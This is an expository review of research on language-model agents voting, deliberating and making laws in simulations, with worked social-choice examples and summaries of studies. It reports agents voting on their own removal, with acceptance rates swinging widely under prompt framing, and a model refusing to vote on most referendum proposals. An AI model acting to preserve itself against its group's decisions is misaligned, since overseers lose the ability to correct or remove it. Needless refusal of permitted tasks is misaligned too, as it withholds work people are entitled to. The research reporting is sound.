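# How Language-Model Agents Vote, Deliberate and Make Laws in Simulated Self-Government

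## What a simulated self-government consists of, and what voting theory says

Simulated self-government is a computer experiment in which several programs, each running on a large language model, share a problem and settle it as human groups do, by arguing, proposing rules, voting and then being bound by the result. A large language model (LLM) is a system, such as GPT or Claude, that produces text in reply to text. The shared problem may be a lake that everyone can overfish, a city budget or the running of a small town. Some researchers want to know how groups of AI systems behave when people let them make decisions together. Others want a cheap substitute for human subjects, or want to find out whether a program could vote on a particular person's behalf.

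Many of the standards researchers use to judge what the agents do come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century. Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black gave it its modern form in the 20th.

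### How an agent casts a vote

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model reads a situation and chooses an action in text, which software then carries out. Researchers write separate code for the memory, the list of permitted actions and the ballot box, and the amount of this code varies a lot. In Emergence World, a simulated town whose clock runs for weeks, an agent can use over 120 tools and has three types of memory, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). An agent that fills in a single test ballot may have no tools or memory.

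A vote begins with a prompt, the text that the software sends to the model. The prompt often opens with a persona, a description of a person (demographics, views, biography) for the model to act out. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) based personas on the survey answers of students in Zurich. One persona is a student from the city's northern district who strongly prefers transport projects and does not care about their cost.

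A simulated self-government also includes a history of events. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents elect the leader of a fishing community. The software stores each event as a dated line and pastes ten of these lines into the agent's next prompt. A voter named Luke has no memory of the election beyond these lines, which include "I voted for Julia" and "Julia is the current leader".

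The last part is the proposal. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) includes a complete ballot. Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven fish per round to survive. The prompt states that the model is a voting member of the community, that five agents need 35 fish per round and that the lake can regrow only 28. It then gives the proposed law, a few lines of Python that find the agent named Alex and set that agent to inactive, along with a line in plain English stating that Alex leaves the game. The final message states that the model is Alex and asks for its vote.

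The model answers in text, in a format set by the prompt. One labelled line holds a yes or no to the law, another a yes or no to whether the voter sees any moral cost, and a third a reason in a sentence or two. Software then extracts the vote from the first line, and the result is called the parsed ballot. Researchers have to decide what to do when the extraction fails. In another of Rehm's tests, 18 of 2,400 planned ballots dropped out because the request failed or the reply did not parse, all of them from two models by the company Mistral. That loss is too small to matter much, but in an assembly of five, one unreadable reply can decide whether a law passes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) keeps unreadable ballots in the data, scores each as if the agent had voted its true preferences, and reports their rate separately.

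Alex's ballot was a test outside the game, so it had no consequences. In the full game, the software first runs each proposed law on a copy of the simulated world to catch errors and list the effects for the voters. It then counts the votes and, if a majority approves, applies the law to the real state of the game in that round and every later one until the agents repeal it. In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent named Luke proposed an emergency cap on the population. The preview listed four of the five agents for removal, including Luke. The law passed by 3 votes to 2, and the software removed all four.

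A vote does not have such force in every simulation. In Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, voters see the candidates' agendas in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. The winner's agenda then appears in every agent's prompt, but each agent can still catch as much as it likes. In Emergence World, a proposal needs 70% of the vote, and a separate LLM that the residents cannot see then carries out the decision, for example by amending the constitution or removing a resident (*Emergence World*, 2026). These differences matter for any claim about whether agents obey their own laws, because an agent can ignore an agenda it voted for but cannot refuse to be removed.

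### Participant, stand-in or delegate

If Alex votes against the law, a researcher could draw three different conclusions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One reading treats the agent as a participant, so the claim that an agent in this position votes to stay is about AI systems, whatever a human would do. This reading matters in practice because, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, people may ask LLM agents to take part in collective decisions or to choose among the outputs of other systems. It needs evidence that the behaviour recurs across repeated runs, models and changes in wording. Alex's ballot shows that the last requirement is hard to meet. With no addition to the prompt, agents accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots when the lake could not feed everyone. When Rehm placed a short note about communal duty before the same ballot, the figure rose to 91%,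 and with a note about self-interest it fell to 2.5%. These notes change more than the wording, since the communal one praises hard sacrifices and promises that the community's survival will reward them, and Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do. Even so, a general statement that LLM agents refuse to sacrifice themselves, or that they agree to, would be wrong unless it specified the prompt.

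On another reading, the agent is meant to behave as a given human or human group would. This is a claim about people, so testing it requires human data. Yang and colleagues used the votes of 180 students who had divided 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 city projects in an online experiment, and gave 180 LLM voters the same list and voting instructions. They compared the two groups' overall rankings of the projects using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of projects that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings −1. They compared each student with the matching agent using the Jaccard index, which is the number of projects both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If each picks five projects and three are the same, the index is 3/7, or about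 0.43.

Both measures are necessary because individual errors can cancel out. A simulated electorate could reproduce the city's favourite projects while getting nearly every voter wrong. A match with a famous election is even weaker evidence, since the result may have been in the model's training data. Faulkner and colleagues mention this concern about simulations of US elections.

In the remaining interpretation, the program is a delegate agent that votes or speaks for a particular person who has told it their views. Proposals to replace politicians with "digital twins" of voters date back to at least 2018. A delegate must be accurate for the person it represents, not only on average, because that person has no other delegate. The evidence must show that the agent's choices match the person's own on questions the person has not already answered for it, and that the person agreed to the arrangement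 and can correct it. Yang and colleagues cite a different standard, from a 2023 paper by Jarrett and co-authors, in which representation succeeds if the group decision is the same as it would have been with the real voters. Depending on the voting rule, a delegate could meet that standard even with a wrong ballot.

### Five rules and nine voters

A voting rule takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner. The list of every voter's ranking is called the preference profile, and different rules can pick different winners from the same profile. In one example, nine voters rank three options from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

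| Rule | How it works | Count for the nine voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each voter names one option; most votes wins | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Approval | Each voter approves any number of options; most approvals wins | Depends on how many options each voter approves | A, B or C |
| Borda | With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1, a last place 0 | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
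| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice, until one option remains | B drops out, then C 5, A 4 | C |
| Copeland | Every pair of options meets in a majority vote; a win earns 1 point, a tie one half | B 2, C 1, A 0 | B |

Option A has the most first-choice votes, but the other five voters all rank it last. B has the fewest first-choice votes, but nobody ranks it last. In one-to-one votes, B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3. This makes B the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. Plurality elects A even though it loses both of its one-to-one votes, a possibility Borda noticed in the 18th century.

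Under approval voting, these rankings alone do not determine the winner, because they do not show which options each voter finds acceptable. If all nine approve only their favourite, A wins. If all approve their top two, B wins with nine approvals. If the two B, C, A voters approve both B and C while everybody else approves only their favourite, C wins with five. An experimenter therefore has to define an honest approval ballot before checking whether an agent's ballot is honest. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define it as approving the top half of one's ranking, rounded up.

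Borda and Copeland agree in this example, but they can choose different winners in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives Condorcet's example of an 81-voter election in which Borda's rule does not elect the Condorcet winner. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that every rule that awards points by position fails to elect the Condorcet winner in some election. Whether this is a defect is still disputed, and the mathematician Donald Saari has argued that the Borda winner is the better choice in Condorcet's example.

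The nine-voter example also shows that an accuracy figure for delegate agents means little unless one knows which rule will count their ballots. Suppose the four voters who rank the options A, B, C use delegates that get their first choice right but swap the other two, reporting A, C, B. Under plurality, A still wins. Under Borda, the scores become C 12, A 8, B 7, so the winner changes from B to C and the four voters have helped elect the option they like least. The winner under Copeland's rule also changes from B to C.

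Many votes in the simulations avoid these conflicts because agents vote only yes or no on a single law. With two options, there is no serious alternative to majority rule, although a designer may require more than a majority, as Emergence World does with its 70% threshold. The conflicts return when agents choose among several drafts or can amend a law and vote again.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

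The nine voters at least have a Condorcet winner. Some groups do not. Let three voters rank the options as follows:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Suppose three voters are choosing among options A, B and C, and that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the group adopts, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. If the group votes on pairs and stops after two rounds, the order of voting decides the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if it is between B and C.

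Arrow asked whether a cleverer procedure could avoid this. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets certain conditions. In the form in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, there are five:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
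- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group (weak Pareto).
- No voter is such that the group always shares that voter's strict preferences, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, as the example with three voters shows. Borda's rule always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Among the nine voters, A and C tied with 8 points each. After the delegates' mix-up, C led A by 12 to 8, although the order of A and C was unchanged on every ballot.

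Limits on voters' preferences can also prevent majority cycles. Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if the options lie along a line, say from left to right, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The nine voters fit this pattern, with B in the middle.

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, and their names can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one member of a three-person committee, Zelig, has no views and copies whoever sits nearest. His side always has at least two of the three votes, so under majority voting he meets the technical definition of a dictator, although he leads nobody. Groups of agents that imitate each other could also contain dictators in this sense.

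### What an experiment can test

Arrow's theorem is about voting rules and, as the encyclopedia notes, holds under any interpretation of its terms, so it applies whether the voters are people or programs. If an experiment reported that instant runoff had elected A from the nine ballots above, the counting code would have a bug. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to any kind of voter. It shows that every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners and no element of chance sometimes rewards a false ballot, but it does not predict that any given voter will find that ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues state that their benchmark tests whether a model can find such a ballot in a concrete election, not whether the theorem is true.

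Agents can contradict voting theory only by violating its assumptions about voters. The standard theory assumes that each voter has a complete and consistent ranking of the options, but an agent may not have one. It could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when asked about each pair, or change its ranking when the options appear in a different order. Yang and colleagues varied the order of the project list to look for such order effects.

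The theory also needs an account of how voters get from a ranking to a ballot. *Voting Methods* distinguishes sincere voters, who submit the ballot that best reflects their opinion, from strategic voters, who submit the ballot they expect to bring the best result, given what they know of the others. In the nine-voter example under plurality, if the two voters who rank B, C, A are sincere, they vote for B, and A, their last choice, wins. If both are strategic, they vote for C, which beats A by 5 to 4. Only observation can show whether an agent votes sincerely or strategically.

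How often the difficult profiles occur is also an empirical question. Nine agents that run on one model without distinct personas might all submit the same ranking. Plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland would then elect the same option, and no cycle could arise. This would not mean that the group had overcome Arrow's theorem, because the experiment would not have tested the profiles on which the theorem's conditions conflict. A researcher who wants to see how agents handle a cycle has to write the disagreement into their personas. Such agreement also bears on the Condorcet jury theorem, which guarantees that majorities are right more often than single voters only if the voters are better than chance and err independently. An experiment can measure both conditions.

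## How language models fill in ballots

In Yang and colleagues' Zurich experiment, published in 2024, students and agents filled in the same ballots. The 24 projects covered every combination of four districts, three topics (nature, culture and transport) and two prices (5,000 or 10,000 francs), so the votes showed whether a voter favoured a district, a topic or a low price. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, and later studies have repeated parts of the comparison with newer models.

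### Students and agents in Zurich

When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24. LLaMA-2 agents clustered around 7, and the median GPT-4 agent approved 5. Under approval voting, the winner can change when voters all approve a similar number of projects.

Yang and colleagues also used three other formats, in which voters approved exactly five projects, ranked their top five, or distributed ten points. They compared the overall rankings that the formats produced. Kendall's τ between formats averaged 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Ignoring ties, two formats on average put about 90% of project pairs in the same order for the students, but only about 72% for LLaMA-2. People are therefore sensitive to the format too, but less than the models are. LLaMA-2 agents also often gave out more than their ten points.

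Without personas, the agents' ballots matched those of individual students only slightly better than chance. The average Jaccard index between an agent's ballot and the matching student's was 0.14 for LLaMA-2 and 0.18 for GPT-4, compared with about 0.13 for two ballots of five projects drawn at random from 24. Personas raised the scores to 0.21 for LLaMA-2 and 0.30 for GPT-4. A score of 0.30 means that agent and student shared slightly more than two projects out of five. Personas also brought the group ranking closer to the students', raising GPT-4's τ from 0.39 to 0.54. Asking the agents to reason about their interests before voting made no significant difference.

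Personas also made GPT-4 agents favour their own district and favourite topic too much. The students gave these nearly half their votes, and the agents with personas gave them more. A persona that lists a person's interests seems to leave out their willingness to vote for other people's. Without personas, GPT-4 agents were biased towards transport instead. They gave a free bike-repair workshop more than five times as many votes as the students did, perhaps because the prompt described every voter as a university student.

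LLaMA-2 agents favoured the 5,000-franc projects, whereas the students gave most of their votes to the 10,000-franc ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that attention to cost could make agents useful as advisers. But it is a mistake when agents vote in the students' place, because the students preferred the more expensive projects.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 made GPT-4's ballots much more diverse. The average Jaccard distance between ballots (1 minus the Jaccard index) rose from 0.44 to 0.67, while τ against the students barely fell, from 0.39 to 0.37. But random variation is a poor substitute for disagreement between people, because a student who wants more night buses will probably still want them tomorrow, while an agent that chose them by chance may not choose them again.

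### A real budget vote in Aarau

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version in *EPJ Data Science*, February 2026) moved the comparison to a real vote. In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs on 33 possible projects. Each of the 1,703 voters distributed ten points among at least three projects. The researchers built personas for 505 of them from survey answers about their background, politics and priorities. They also simulated 3,314 survey respondents choosing among five hypothetical projects, and about 17,000 Americans voting in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They used six language models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama3-8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1), but did not test every model on every election.

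The researchers compared an agent's ballot with a human's by taking every pair of options in which the human preferred one to the other and checking whether the agent's ballot had the same preference. On average, the agent's ballot matched 84.5% of these preferences in the US elections, 28% when there were five projects and 5.7% when there were 33.

These figures are hard to compare because random guessing scores higher on some ballots than on others. Random guessing between two presidential candidates is right half the time, and the American personas often stated the voter's party and ideology. With 33 projects, an agent that approved three at random would match only 8 or 9% of the preferences on a human approval ballot. A score of 5.7% is therefore no evidence that the agents could tell what a particular resident of Aarau wanted.

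The survey answers may be a bigger problem than the language models. A conventional neural network trained to predict ballots from the same answers did only 1.7% better than the language models, which suggests that the answers contained little information about how people would vote. Removing the voters' stated project preferences from the personas reduced the match with their real ballots the most.

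Majumdar and colleagues also report that human ballots were 97% consistent across formats, against 69 to 76% for most of the models. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers derived the residents' approval and single-choice ballots in the real vote from the points they had given, so those ballots would almost always match. The Zurich figures are a fairer guide.

### Why equal shares changed less

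In Aarau, the agents matched human voters much more closely in group results than in individual ballots, especially under proportional rules, which aim to give each group of voters influence in line with its size. When agents replaced all the voters, the outcomes under two such rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, matched the human outcomes by 69.9% on average. This was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy, a simpler rule that funds the most popular projects in turn until the money runs out.

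Equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. Suppose ten voters have 1,000 francs to spend:

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Utilitarian greedy | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike lane | 600 | Voters 1 to 6 | Funded | Funded |
| Concert | 400 | Voters 1 to 5 | Funded | Not funded |
| Garden | 300 | Voters 7 to 10 | Not funded | Funded |

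The count under equal shares goes as follows:

1. Each voter receives 100 francs.
2. The bike lane has the most supporters. The six of them pay 100 francs each, which covers the cost and uses up their money.
3. The concert is next, but its five supporters have nothing left.
4. The garden's four supporters pay 75 francs each, so it goes ahead.

Utilitarian greedy spends the whole budget on voters 1 to 6. Equal shares also gives voters 7 to 10 something but leaves 100 francs unspent, so a city needs another rule for the remainder.

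Now suppose that agents vote for everyone, and that the agents of voters 4 and 5 leave out the concert. The concert drops to three votes, so utilitarian greedy funds the garden instead, while the result under equal shares stays the same. If the only error is that voter 6's agent leaves out the bike lane, utilitarian greedy still funds the bike lane and the concert. But under equal shares, the bike lane's five remaining supporters have only 500 francs, so it fails and the concert is funded instead. Bad ballots can therefore change the result under equal shares too, and its stability depends on which projects are up for a vote.

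At least 21 of Aarau's 33 projects cost 5,000 francs or less, and together those 21 cost 56,330 francs, only a little more than the budget. Equal shares tends to fund cheap projects, so with this list it will pick many of the same ones from very different ballots. Majumdar and colleagues give a similar explanation, that cheap projects need little support to win. When they removed 80% of the human voters at random, without adding any agents, about 83% of the equal-shares winners stayed the same. Much of the resilience therefore comes from the rule and the list of projects, regardless of the quality of the agents' ballots.

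Equal shares also picks more winners than utilitarian greedy, which makes overlap more likely. When the researchers counted only as many winners as utilitarian greedy had, the advantage of equal shares shrank to 22.8%.

In another test, agents replaced only part of the electorate. The researchers took 252 residents who had voted and answered surveys before and after the vote, and treated those with low engagement, low trust or poor digital skills as if they had stayed at home. They then measured how much of the lost agreement with the full human result the agents could restore. In the most favourable case, 94 agents, equal to 37% of the original electorate, stood in for 126 residents with low engagement. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50% more of the loss than replacing randomly chosen voters did. But all of these "abstainers" had voted and completed two surveys, so the test does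 not measure how well agents would represent people who really do stay at home.

### Errors that many agents share

Scattered mistakes can cancel out, but no voting rule corrects an error that many agents make in the same direction. Equal shares protects a minority only when the minority's ballots express its views. If the agents of voters 7 to 10 all leave out the garden, the ballots will show no support for it. The Aarau results may include an error of this kind, since support for projects for the elderly predicted a poorer match between a resident and the agent.

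The order of the options can also cause a shared error if all agents see the same list. When Yang and colleagues reversed the list of 24 projects, LLaMA-2's group ranking changed so much that τ between the old and new rankings was −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less. But when they kept the projects in place and reversed only the ID numbers, some of GPT-4's least popular projects rose in the ranking. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list. The agents' explanations of their votes sounded convincing throughout, so the problem was visible only in the vote totals.

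Later results vary by model and task. Majumdar and colleagues found that reordering Aarau's 33 projects left most choices unaffected, although Llama3-8B picked about two more projects when they appeared in their original order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports a clearer pattern on questions with a correct answer, where models favoured the start of the list more as the number of options grew, even though the correct answers remained evenly spread. The shift was largest in smaller models, and a control with reversed numbering suggested that the main cause was the options' position rather than their numbers.

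Human voters show order effects too. In a 2013 study of California local elections, Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that first-listed candidates won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect. The Zurich data cannot show whether order affected the students less than the agents, because the human experiment did not vary it.

In one comparison, sorting songs by popularity may even have influenced people more than agents. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents on 13 models choose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decide which songs to recommend. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and the researchers measured how far their recommendations departed from those of agents who saw no counts. The average departure was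 about nine times the human figure when the titles were in random order, but only about four times when the most popular came first, so sorting must have had a proportionally larger effect on the people. The comparison is rough because the human data came from an older experiment that used real music and also changed the layout from a grid to a list.

An election organiser can reduce order effects by shuffling the list for each voter, so that the same options don't benefit every time. A political lean has no equally simple remedy.

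### Political lean in newer models

Earlier studies mostly found that chatbots lean left, but those studies used questionnaires about principles and policy proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether the lean carries over to concrete votes. On a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, 66 models generally agreed more with left-wing members of parliament than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave eight leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. These eight models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but agreed with them 22 points less than with Die Mitte on the referendums. The size of this shift is uncertain because the questionnaire offered four answers and the ballots only two.

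Some models mostly voted no. Grok 4.20 approved 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large approved 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Swiss voters accepted either 22 or 24 of the proposals, since GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times and differed from the electorate only once. Grok matched the electorate on 60% of the votes, not far above the 50 to 54% it would have matched by always voting no.

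The language of the proposals also changed how some models voted. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. The models' shifts did not follow the divide between French- and German-speaking Swiss voters. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to vote on 98% of the proposals when it received short German summaries, but on only 13% when it received the full booklet.

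In Germany, a different Gemini model was biased towards the far right. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them. The model then recommended a party to each voter. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, although only about 15% had voted for it. That gap alone is weak evidence of bias, since people also vote for reasons other than these three issues.

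Atkinson and Saproza therefore compared the recommendations with those of a simple formula that adds up the distances between a voter's positions and each party's, weighted by importance, and picks the closest party. The formula chose the AfD for about 19% of the voters. It chose the left-wing party Die Linke for 5%, while Gemini did so for under 2%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. If agents cast such ballots in a proportional election, they would raise the AfD's share of seats by about ten points.

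### Simulations that match a known election

Simulations of national elections seem easy to test, since anyone can compare them with the actual result. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential race in seven swing states, using 1,000 agents per state with personas based on census and religion data. Each agent read a summary of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, then gave the probability that it would vote for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris or neither. In the simulation, Trump won six of the states and lost Nevada to Harris by 0.17 points, whereas he actually won all seven.

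The match is weak evidence, even though the model, a version of Qwen-Max from April 2024, predates the election and so cannot have read the result. Six of the other models Zhou and colleagues tried scored better, giving Trump all seven states. One of these, Llama 3.1, predicted he would get between 71% and 74% of the vote in each state, though all seven were closely fought. A model with a large enough bias towards the winner can therefore score well when only the number of correct states is counted. A version of Qwen-Max released five months later gave Harris five of the seven, and Zhou and colleagues call their choice of the earlier version "fortuitous".

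Small changes to the prompt also changed the results. Across eight versions of the background text, which the researchers considered neutral, Harris's support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36% to 59%. In another test, the researchers changed only the order of the candidates' names in the answer format. One agent, an elderly Protestant woman, had given Trump 0.3 and Harris 0.5. After the swap, she gave Harris 0.3 and Trump 0.5, keeping the numbers in the same order. The researchers did not test these variations on human voters.

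A model's training data may also include the results of older elections, but its simulated votes may still not match them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes simulated US elections in which a language model wrote the voters' personas. As the model added more detail to the personas, the electorate moved further left, until every state voted Democratic in one simulation of the 2024 election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also drifted left, although both results were presumably in the models' training data.

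Memory is a bigger concern with GPT-5.4, which matched 47 of the 48 Swiss referendum results. Barmettler looked for signs of it by comparing each model's results on votes held before and after its release. Command A matched the electorate on 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick on 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later rate by 12.5 points and the test could easily miss a moderate effect of memory.

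## False ballots, traded votes and control of the agenda

In the Zurich and Aarau comparisons, an agent's ballot was wrong when it differed from what a person had chosen. A ballot can also be false because the voter misstates its own preferences to get a better result. Social choice theory calls this manipulation, a term that does not imply fraud. Agents can also gain by trading votes or by deciding what the others vote on.

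### When a false ballot pays

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that use rankings to choose a single winner without any element of chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and there is no dictator, meaning a voter who always gets their favourite among the possible winners. Under every such rule, there is at least one set of voters' preferences for which a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while all other ballots stay the same.

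Some voting rules avoid the problem the theorem describes, but they have drawbacks. If the organiser draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, nobody can gain by lying, but one eccentric voter may decide the election. Majority voting between two options also removes the incentive to lie. An agent that votes yes or no on a single law, and cares only about that law, has no reason to vote against its preferences.

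The nine voters from the earlier example show how manipulation works. Four rank the options A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. Suppose ties go to C first, then A, then B. Under plurality, if everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes to C's three and B's two. If one of the B, C, A voters votes for C instead, A and C tie at four and C wins. That voter prefers C to A, so the false ballot produces a result they like better. If ties went to A, both B, C, A voters would have to switch, as in the earlier example of strategic voting.

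Copeland's rule elects B when everyone votes honestly. One of the C, B, A voters can prevent this by reporting C, A, B instead. A then beats B by 5 to 4, while B still beats C and C still beats A. The false ballot has created a majority cycle in which each option has one point, and the tie-break elects C, this voter's favourite.

No single voter can gain by casting a false ballot under Borda or instant runoff in this election, but two voters acting together could gain under instant runoff. It elects C when everyone votes honestly. If two of the voters who rank the candidates A, B, C put B first instead, A is eliminated and B, whom they prefer to C, wins by 6 to 3. Whether false ballots help therefore depends on the voting rule, the other ballots, the tie-break and voters' ability to coordinate.

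### A benchmark that has no model results yet

The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tests whether an agent can find these opportunities. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The agent sees its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program, which the researchers call an oracle, then tries every ballot the agent could have cast. With five options, there are at most 120 rankings, or 32 sets of options to approve. This shows whether any false ballot would have given the agent a better result than an honest one, and which ballots lead to the best possible winner.

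A false ballot can benefit the voter in 300 of the benchmark's 600 elections. The table shows the four main rates, along with the scores of a voter that picks a valid ballot at random.

| Rate | Elections it covers | What the agent did | Random voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A false ballot can pay off | Cast a false ballot that elected an option it prefers | 22.0% |
| Optimal | A false ballot can pay off | Got the best winner that any ballot could bring | 20.8% |
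| Near-miss | A false ballot can pay off | Cast a false ballot that brought no improvement | 70.8% |
| False manipulation | No false ballot can pay off | Cast a false ballot anyway | 92.8% |

An honest voter scores zero on all four rates, while a perfect strategist scores 100% on the first two and zero on the others. Separating the rates matters because a model may write convincingly about tactics and still miscount the votes.

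Random ballots, used as a baseline, succeed in 29.9% of the instant-runoff elections where manipulation can benefit the voter, but in only 12.8% of such Borda elections. A model that succeeded 25% of the time would therefore do nearly twice as well as chance under Borda but worse than chance under instant runoff.

The plan is to run four models with four prompts, which ask for an honest vote, ask for the best result, praise honest voting or describe the model as an expert in voting theory. This would produce 9,600 responses. But the paper contains no results from any language model, so it cannot yet answer the question in its title, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*

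Voters submit full rankings even under plurality, which counts only first places. If an agent accidentally swaps its second and third choices, the benchmark records a false ballot, although the swap cannot affect the result. The near-miss and false manipulation rates for plurality could therefore measure carelessness as well as strategy.

The benchmark shows the agent every other ballot, a condition that also encourages people to manipulate. Kube and Puppe's *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?* found surprisingly little manipulation in laboratory elections under Borda's rule, even among people who knew more than others about the group's preferences. The rate rose significantly when they also knew how the others had voted.

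### Reacting to a poll

A voter who sees only a poll has a harder problem than one who sees the ballots. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to a poll. In each election, 100 agents with personas and simulated finances chose among seven parties. They voted once without information, then saw the totals and voted again. Each of four small open models was tested with ten such electorates.

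The researchers measured the concentration of votes with the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Four candidates with equal support give a value of 4. Theory predicts a value of about 2 in a race for one seat, because supporters of candidates with no realistic chance should move to one of the two front-runners. After the poll, the number fell from 4.22 to 2.27 with Qwen3-14B, from 2.89 to 2.45 with gpt-oss-20b and from 2.59 to 1.80 with Gemma-4-12B. With Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 4.61 to 1.48, roughly the value when one candidate has 80% of the vote and another has 20%.

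A bandwagon effect, in which agents join whoever is ahead, may explain much of these falls, even though they look like tactical voting. The same agents also voted under proportional representation with five seats, where small parties can win seats and voters have less reason to abandon them. Qwen's number still fell just as far, from 4.40 to 2.20, and Llama's fell from 4.84 to 2.44.

Onami and colleagues report that nearly all the Qwen and Gemma agents that switched in single-seat races did so strategically. However, they treat a candidate as viable only if it ranks within the number of seats, so in a single-seat race only the leader qualifies. A voter who abandons a close runner-up for the leader therefore seems to count as strategic, although under voting theory that voter should normally stay with the runner-up. With two to four seats, where following the leader is less likely to pass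 the test, only about half of Qwen's switches were strategic.

The prompt could also have suggested the behaviour, but the agents seem to have reacted more to the poll numbers than to its advice. The prompt warned that a vote for a hopeless candidate might be wasted, permitted strategic voting and named the likely winners. Removing all of this while keeping the vote counts barely changed how concentrated the votes were. When the researchers shuffled the counts among the candidates, Gemma's votes became more spread out.

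Some people also vote for whoever leads the poll. Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, paid over 300 people according to which of three candidates won. When their favourite was last in the poll, 65 to 70% of participants voted for their second choice. When their favourite was second, a significant fraction voted for the leader, whom they liked less, although this could only hurt them. A small group seemed to vote at random, and another always voted for its favourite.

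It is often unclear which vote is the tactical one. *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a voter who values five candidates at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points. In a poll, the candidates have 25, 70, 20, 100 and 80 votes, in that order. If the voter expects the result to follow the poll closely, they should choose the fourth candidate, who is worth only 10 points but can beat the fifth. A voter who thinks the result is very uncertain should choose the second, worth 30. Both choices maximise the voter's expected gain, so a researcher cannot call either a mistake without knowing what the voter believed.

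Fairstein and colleagues then tried to predict over 14,000 decisions by 520 people, along with data from two earlier experiments. The most accurate voting model they tested was a simple one in which people weigh how much they like each candidate against that candidate's popularity. It predicted decisions clearly better than a model in which voters calculate the chance of breaking a tie. Some people chose a candidate who was less popular than another and whom they also liked less, which no sensible strategy can explain.

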